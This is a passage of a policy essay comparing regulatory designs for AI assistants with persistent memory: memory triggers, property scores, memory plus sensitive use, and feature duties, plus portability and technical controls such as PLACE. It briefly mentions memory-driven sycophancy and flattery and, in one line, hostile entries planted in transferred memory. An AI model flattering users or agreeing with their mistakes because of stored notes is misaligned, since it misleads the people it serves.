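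A rule based on memory would also have to deal with retraining. A company that trained a separate model on each user's chats would have built a very thorough memory, but it could argue that it had saved only weights, not information about anyone. If the law counted all training on chats as memory, it would cover even a chatbot with its memory switched off, because the next version of the model may have learned from old conversations. A better rule would cover systems in which a person's earlier sessions affect that person's later answers more than they affect other people's.

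A definition could apply that distinction to all these cases. Let A(q, h) be the system's answer to request q from a user with history h, where h includes only what happened more than a set number of hours ago. The system has memory if

A(q, h) ≠ A(q, ∅)

where ∅ means no history and the difference is systematic, not the ordinary variation between a model's answers. Investigators could test this with two accounts. It wouldn't matter whether the information was in a note, in a long conversation, on another company's server or in the weights. The law would have to specify that a profile written by the system still counts as history when the user uploads it.

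Because this definition covers every kind of memory, it would be hard to evade, but it would also apply to many harmless products, such as a translation tool that remembers someone prefers Spanish.

### When nearly every product has memory

Suppose there are 100 AI products on the market and 10 of them are harmful. Nine of the 10 harmful products have memory, and so do 81 of the other 90. A memory trigger puts 90 products in the stricter class, and the share of them that are harmful is

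9 / (9 + 81) = 10%

That was the share before anyone applied the rule, so using the rule to decide which products to examine works no better than choosing 90 at random.

Memory could still be the cause of the harm in all nine products, but the trigger would be useless for finding them. A feature helps identify harmful products only if it is more common among them than among harmless ones, and here 90% of both groups have memory.

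The same trigger would have worked much better when memory was rare. If only 9 of the 90 harmless products had memory, half of the products in the stricter class would be harmful. A memory trigger can therefore become less useful as memory spreads, even if nobody evades it. A regulator can update a compute threshold by changing the number, but a trigger based on whether a product has memory contains no number to change.

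The rule could instead cover only products that infer sensitive traits about their users, such as depression or debt. Suppose 7 of the harmful products and 9 of the harmless ones do this.

| What the rule counts | Harmful products caught | Harmless products caught | Share of caught products that are harmful | Harmful products missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any persistent memory | 9 | 81 | 10% | 1 |
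| Any persistent memory, while it is still rare | 9 | 9 | 50% | 1 |
| Inferred sensitive traits | 7 | 9 | 44% | 3 |

Under the narrower rule, the regulator examines 16 products instead of 90, and nearly half of the 16 are harmful. But the rule misses three harmful products instead of one.

These numbers are invented, and the real ones are unknown. Counting inferred traits is a plausible way to find products that threaten privacy or discriminate against people. It's less promising for finding sycophancy, because a note of a user's stated opinion can lead a model to agree with a mistake even if the note contains no sensitive inference.

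A company could also save the raw conversations instead of its inferences, and have the model infer each time that the user was depressed. The rule would therefore have to cover inferences drawn from earlier conversations even if the company doesn't store those inferences. The EU KIDS Act proposal does something similar by covering "analysis" as well as information.

### A stricter class for any persistent memory

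The simplest design puts every system with persistent memory in the stricter class. The closest real example is *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026), a voluntary framework for companies that rates AI agents from 1 to 3 on twelve points, including persistence. A stateless agent gets 1, an agent that remembers within a session gets 2, and one with long-term memory gets 3. A 3 on any point puts the agent in the top risk tier, where controls can include outside validation, continuous monitoring and reports to regulators.

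Long-term memory alone is enough to put a system in ARC's top tier, although ARC looks like a graded score. A recipe agent that remembered a user's nut allergy would be in the same tier as a surgical robot.

The framework's examples show how much depends on this one rating. An assistant that answers questions from a company's documents averages 1.17 and is medium risk. Long-term memory would raise its average only to 1.25 but move it to high risk. Agents that handle payments also average 1.25, yet Liu and colleagues rate them as medium risk. They describe these agents as able to use account history across sessions, which should be a 3 for persistence on ARC's scale, but give them a 2. This may be a mistake, but it's also what one would expect if the rule's results seemed too harsh.

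Liu and colleagues argue that no number of low-risk properties should cancel out a high-risk one. That makes sense for a property like the power to take irreversible actions, but less so for memory, because its danger depends heavily on what the system stores and what it can do with that information.

Stanford Law School's *AI Classification*, a permit scheme from 2022, would cover memory only indirectly. It sorts AI into levels A to D and makes a permit mandatory for level D, which includes "robust, long-term autonomy". The scheme doesn't mention memory, but an agent that works alone for months will usually need to carry something over between sessions. Level D also includes self-replication and intelligence beyond a human's, so a chatbot that remembers a user's birthday would fall well short of it.

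The levels come from a 2012 talk about who should be liable when software infringes intellectual property. According to Stanford Law School's *Artificial Intelligence App Taxonomy and Iterative Liability* (2016), level D then meant software that could reprogram itself unpredictably. A note added in 2019 suggests a finer risk score, modelled on the one security experts use for software flaws. The score would rise with a system's autonomy. The European think tank interface also recommends basing legal categories of agents on autonomy. People who design such categories seem to find autonomy a more natural starting point than memory.

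### A score based on six properties

A regulator could use a score to separate the recipe app from more worrying products. Ding and colleagues describe saved state by six properties, which they offer as questions to ask about each item, not as a legal test. The regulator could rate each property from 0 to 2, with 2 the most worrying, and put products that total 7 or more in the stricter class. The ratings below are invented but plausible.

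| Property | Question about a saved item | General assistant | Companion app | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | What permits it to influence an action? | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Scope | For which people, tasks and times can the system use it? | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Mutability | Can someone revise, replace or lock it? | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Provenance | Where did it come from, and when? | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Recoverability | Can someone undo what followed from it? | 1 | 1 | 1 |
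| Actionability | Is it only evidence, or can the system carry it out? | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | | 7 | 6 | 8 |

The coding agent has the highest total because a saved permission may let it run commands, and it can carry out a saved procedure. The assistant scores 2 for scope because it uses the same notes for work, health and home. The companion app only talks, which keeps its total down even though its notes don't show which remark they came from. A recipe app with one allergy note would score about 1.

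This is much better than treating all four alike, but the order is odd. Of the three in the table, the coding agent scores highest and the companion app lowest, although many people worry most about companions. The six properties mainly concern control over what a system does with its state and hardly measure its emotional influence on the user.

The companion's result also depends on the assessor's judgement about recoverability. If someone drops a friend because of a conversation with the app, deleting the memory won't restore the friendship. An assessor who therefore rated recoverability 2 would raise the total to 7 and put the app in the stricter class. Adding up the ratings is also questionable because the properties overlap, as Ding and colleagues point out. For example, a record of where a permission came from is also evidence that the permission is valid.

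Companies could manipulate the weights as well. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) proposes a score that is a weighted average of ratings from 1 to 3 for autonomy, reversibility, how far damage could spread, and how quickly the system's policy changes. Controls become mandatory at 2.5, but each institution chooses its own weights. In one of the paper's examples, a trading agent that keeps learning can be rated 3, 2, 2 and 3. With equal weights, it scores exactly 2.5. If the institution weights the two middle ratings at 30% each and the others at 20% each, it scores 2.4 and avoids the mandatory controls. If a law used such a score, the regulator would need to set the weights.

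Some scoring systems for AI agents leave out memory. *Recursive Governance* (2026) rates agents by their potential impact, their autonomy and the tools they can use. Such a score wouldn't reflect the confessions a companion AI has stored, but an auditor could apply it without reading the notes an agent keeps about anyone.

### Memory combined with a sensitive use or a vulnerable user

The third design requires memory and something else. In symbols, a product is in the stricter class if

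M and (U or V)

where M means that it has persistent memory, U that people use it for something sensitive, such as health or hiring, and V that its users are vulnerable, for instance because they are children. New York's 2025 companion law has roughly this structure, with emotional conversation as the sensitive use. The EU KIDS Act proposal combines memory with the user's age, though it restricts the feature instead of creating a class.

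Requiring both memory and a sensitive use leaves out the recipe app and most coding agents while still covering the companion. But if a law already sets strict rules for a sensitive use, adding a memory requirement can only narrow what those rules cover. A hiring tool that ranks candidates could then avoid the strict rules by not retaining information about them. The combination is more useful where the use alone is too broad a category, such as "emotional conversation", which people can have with almost any chatbot.

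Vulnerability is also hard to establish. A company can check someone's age, with some loss of privacy, but it usually learns that an adult is lonely or ill from what that person tells the product. A rule that applies only when the company knows a user is vulnerable gives it a reason to avoid finding out, while a rule that also applies when it should have known gives it a reason to profile everyone.

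### Rules for the feature, with no new class

A legislature could also create no class and regulate what companies do with memory. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026), which concentrates on risks that developers rarely measure, recommends explicit controls over writing, retention, retrieval and deletion. It acknowledges that the failures it describes may not be equally common in all real products. Each control could become a legal duty:

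- Writing: the assistant can't save an inference such as "depressed" unless the user agrees.
- Retention: entries that nobody has used for a year expire, unless the user has marked them to keep.
- Retrieval: notes about health stay out of answers about shopping, except where safety is at stake.
- Deletion: when a user deletes an entry, the company also deletes the summaries and traits that came from it.

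The selection problem matters less here. If 81 harmless products have to provide a working delete button, their users may even be better off. The duties can also vary with the information, so that a note about a miscarriage gets more protection than a preference for bullet points. The list includes exceptions for cases like the peanut allergy, where forgetting is the greater danger.

The drafters will still miss some harms, and a manipulative product could comply with all four duties.

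### Five products under the four designs

The table shows how the designs would apply to five invented products. The companion app is open to teenagers, the coding agent keeps notes in a project folder, and the credit-scoring tool rates each applicant using documents from the lender and saves nothing afterward.

| Product | Any persistent memory | Score of 7 or more | Memory plus a sensitive use or vulnerable user | Feature rules |
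|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot without memory | Not covered | Not covered (0) | Not covered | No duties |
| General assistant | Stricter class | Stricter class (7) | Depends on the user and the use | All four duties |
| Companion app | Stricter class | Just misses it (6) | Stricter class | All four duties, with most effect on intimate notes |
| Coding agent | Stricter class | Stricter class (8) | Usually not covered | Mostly deletion and expiry of old notes |
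| Credit-scoring tool | Not covered | Not covered (0) | Not covered | No duties |

The credit-scoring tool is the clearest reason not to replace existing triggers with memory. It can lead a lender to refuse someone a mortgage, yet none of the designs covers it. The EU AI Act does, because assessing people's creditworthiness is one of its listed high-risk uses. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the Act's high-risk class depends on regulated products and listed uses. The first and third designs would also cover the tool if it began keeping notes on applicants, but applicants need protection before then.

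The first row has a similar gap. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, a chatbot's warmth affected people far more than its memory did, so a warm chatbot without memory may deserve more attention than a cold one with it.

The third design is hardest to apply to a general assistant. The same software might help one user with spreadsheets and be another's only confidant. Putting the whole product in the stricter class because of the second user would make the rule nearly as broad as the first design. Applying the stricter rules user by user is more precise, but it requires the company to work out which users are confiding in the assistant.

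### The case for regulating outcomes

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, opposes any rule that treats memory as a danger in itself. In *How Personalization Drives Consumer Choice and Autonomy*, ITIF president Daniel Castro calls on policymakers to "regulate harmful outcomes, not memory, learning, or personalization itself".

Part of the argument is that memory gives people more control over their lives. Someone with thousands of products to choose from and little time benefits from a system that has already stored their dietary or accessibility needs. The case is stronger for agents, and Frazier and Joseph (2025) argue in *With AI Agents, 'Memory' Raises Policy and Privacy Questions* that agents' usefulness depends on collecting and acting on memories of users. Castro adds that constant requests for permission can reduce people's control in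 practice by making the tools tiresome to use.

Castro also points to the 2000s, when activists called the radio tags that shops attached to products "spy chips" and warned of mass surveillance. The tags ended up mostly in uses such as toll collection, hotel keycards and stock control. People also say they worry about privacy but keep using personalised services, and even pay for them.

The history of radio tags is a useful warning against panic, but an AI assistant, unlike a tag, can flatter people or give them bad advice about an inheritance. People's use of AI memory is also weaker evidence that they want it than their use of a subscription they chose, because most of the big assistants turn memory on by default and many users may never have decided whether they wanted it.

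Regulating outcomes works best when somebody can see the outcome, as when a personalised scam empties a victim's bank account. But if an assistant never mentions index funds because of an old note in its memory, the user sees no reason to complain, and a regulator who relies on complaints won't hear about it.

Castro's slogan overstates the disagreement with feature rules. ITIF lists six principles: transparency, user control, portability, accountability for outcomes, flexibility for innovation and proportionality. Under user control, Castro wants people to be able to manage memory features and delete what a system has stored. Those are rules about memory, though light ones. Castro's objections apply much more strongly to putting every product with memory in a stricter regulatory class.

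### Competition and the cost of switching

Castro also warns that strict rules favour large companies. ITIF cites studies that found less venture capital for European technology start-ups after the GDPR took effect and an advantage for large platforms that deal directly with their users. Those studies concern a whole data protection law, often in the advertising market, so they don't measure what a memory rule would cost. Such a rule would still cost small companies more per user, because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. A €200,000 assessment would come to €40 a user for a company with 5,000 users and less than half a cent for one with 50 million.

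But leaving memory unregulated can also protect large companies, because an assistant with three years of a user's history has an advantage over a better one that has just launched. ITIF therefore wants people to be able to take their profiles to another service. The GDPR already gives people a right to move data they have provided, but European regulators say that right doesn't cover what a company has inferred. A user could take the budget chats to a rival but might have to leave behind the profile built from them.

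A full right to move memory has its own risks. The transfer could include old errors, hostile entries planted by outsiders, or the user's complaints about a brother. The user might also prefer a fresh start to keeping a label such as "anxious about money" on every service. It would be safer to let people export everything and then choose, item by item, what the new service imports.

Separate memory services would make switching easiest, because users could change assistants and keep their stored notes. They would also make it easiest for companies to claim that neither the assistant nor the store is a system with memory. A law that encouraged such services would need to make the memory company responsible for access and deletion, and the assistant's provider responsible for how the assistant uses the notes.

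### What technical controls could make enforceable

A duty to keep health notes out of shopping answers does little good if nobody can check compliance. Hu, Shuai and Chien (2026), in *Memory, Know Your Place*, built PLACE, software that sits between an assistant and its memory store. When information changes, PLACE updates the store and reads it back to confirm the change. When a question arrives, it passes on only the memories eligible for that question. For example, if a flight is rescheduled, the old time should no longer influence an answer about when to leave.

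The researchers tested the two controls separately and together on two small models, using the memory product Mem0. With PLACE, the scores for how well the store matched the true facts rose from 0.49 and 0.41 to the maximum of 1.

Their test of the second control could be useful to regulators. They made 48 pairs of cases. The two cases in each pair had the same question and the same permitted memories, and differed only in their irrelevant history. If the answer changed, ineligible information had leaked into it. When the store was correct but nothing controlled what the model received, the answer changed in 6 pairs for the larger model and 4 for the smaller one. With the control, it never changed, and in a separate test the models still received all the memories they needed. A regulator could require results from a test like this without seeing any real user's data, because the histories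 can be invented.

Finding no leaks in 48 pairs is still compatible with a true leak rate of about 6%. Hu and colleagues also used only one history, of 302 turns. Even with both controls, about a third of the questions failed their strictest combined test.

The biggest limitation is that the researchers gave PLACE a trusted interpretation of each update and question, so the experiment didn't test whether an assistant can interpret them correctly. A real assistant has to work out whether "I can't do satay any more" refers to an allergy, a diet or a bad experience. A law that treats health information differently depends on the assistant getting this right.

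Legal and technical meanings of "forgetting" can also differ. *Is Agent Memory a Database?* (Orogat and Mansour, 2026) criticises memory stores that keep an old project deadline beside the new one and may return either. Its proposed replacement makes unimportant information fade gradually and moves some of it to an archive, where it remains recoverable. This is sensible for project deadlines, but a user who wants a miscarriage forgotten may need the record deleted, and a law would have to state that this kind of forgetting does not count as deletion.

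In Orogat and Mansour's design, each use of a memory makes it less likely to fade. That protects a deadline someone asks about every week, but it could also preserve a wrong conclusion. If an assistant mistakenly noted that a user was "anxious about money" and consulted that note before every financial answer, the note would become one of the last to disappear. A rule that lets unused entries expire wouldn't remove it, so the user would need a way to see and correct it.

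Undoing the effects of a bad memory is harder than deleting it. Of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues reviewed, only 27 included any way to roll back decisions affected by saved state, and none reported how well recovery worked after the state had been corrupted, or what it cost. They caution that their collection isn't exhaustive, though they searched specifically for work on this subject. A legislature can reasonably require a company to delete a false note about a customer, but it would be premature to require an agent to reverse every payment, email and booking that resulted from the note.
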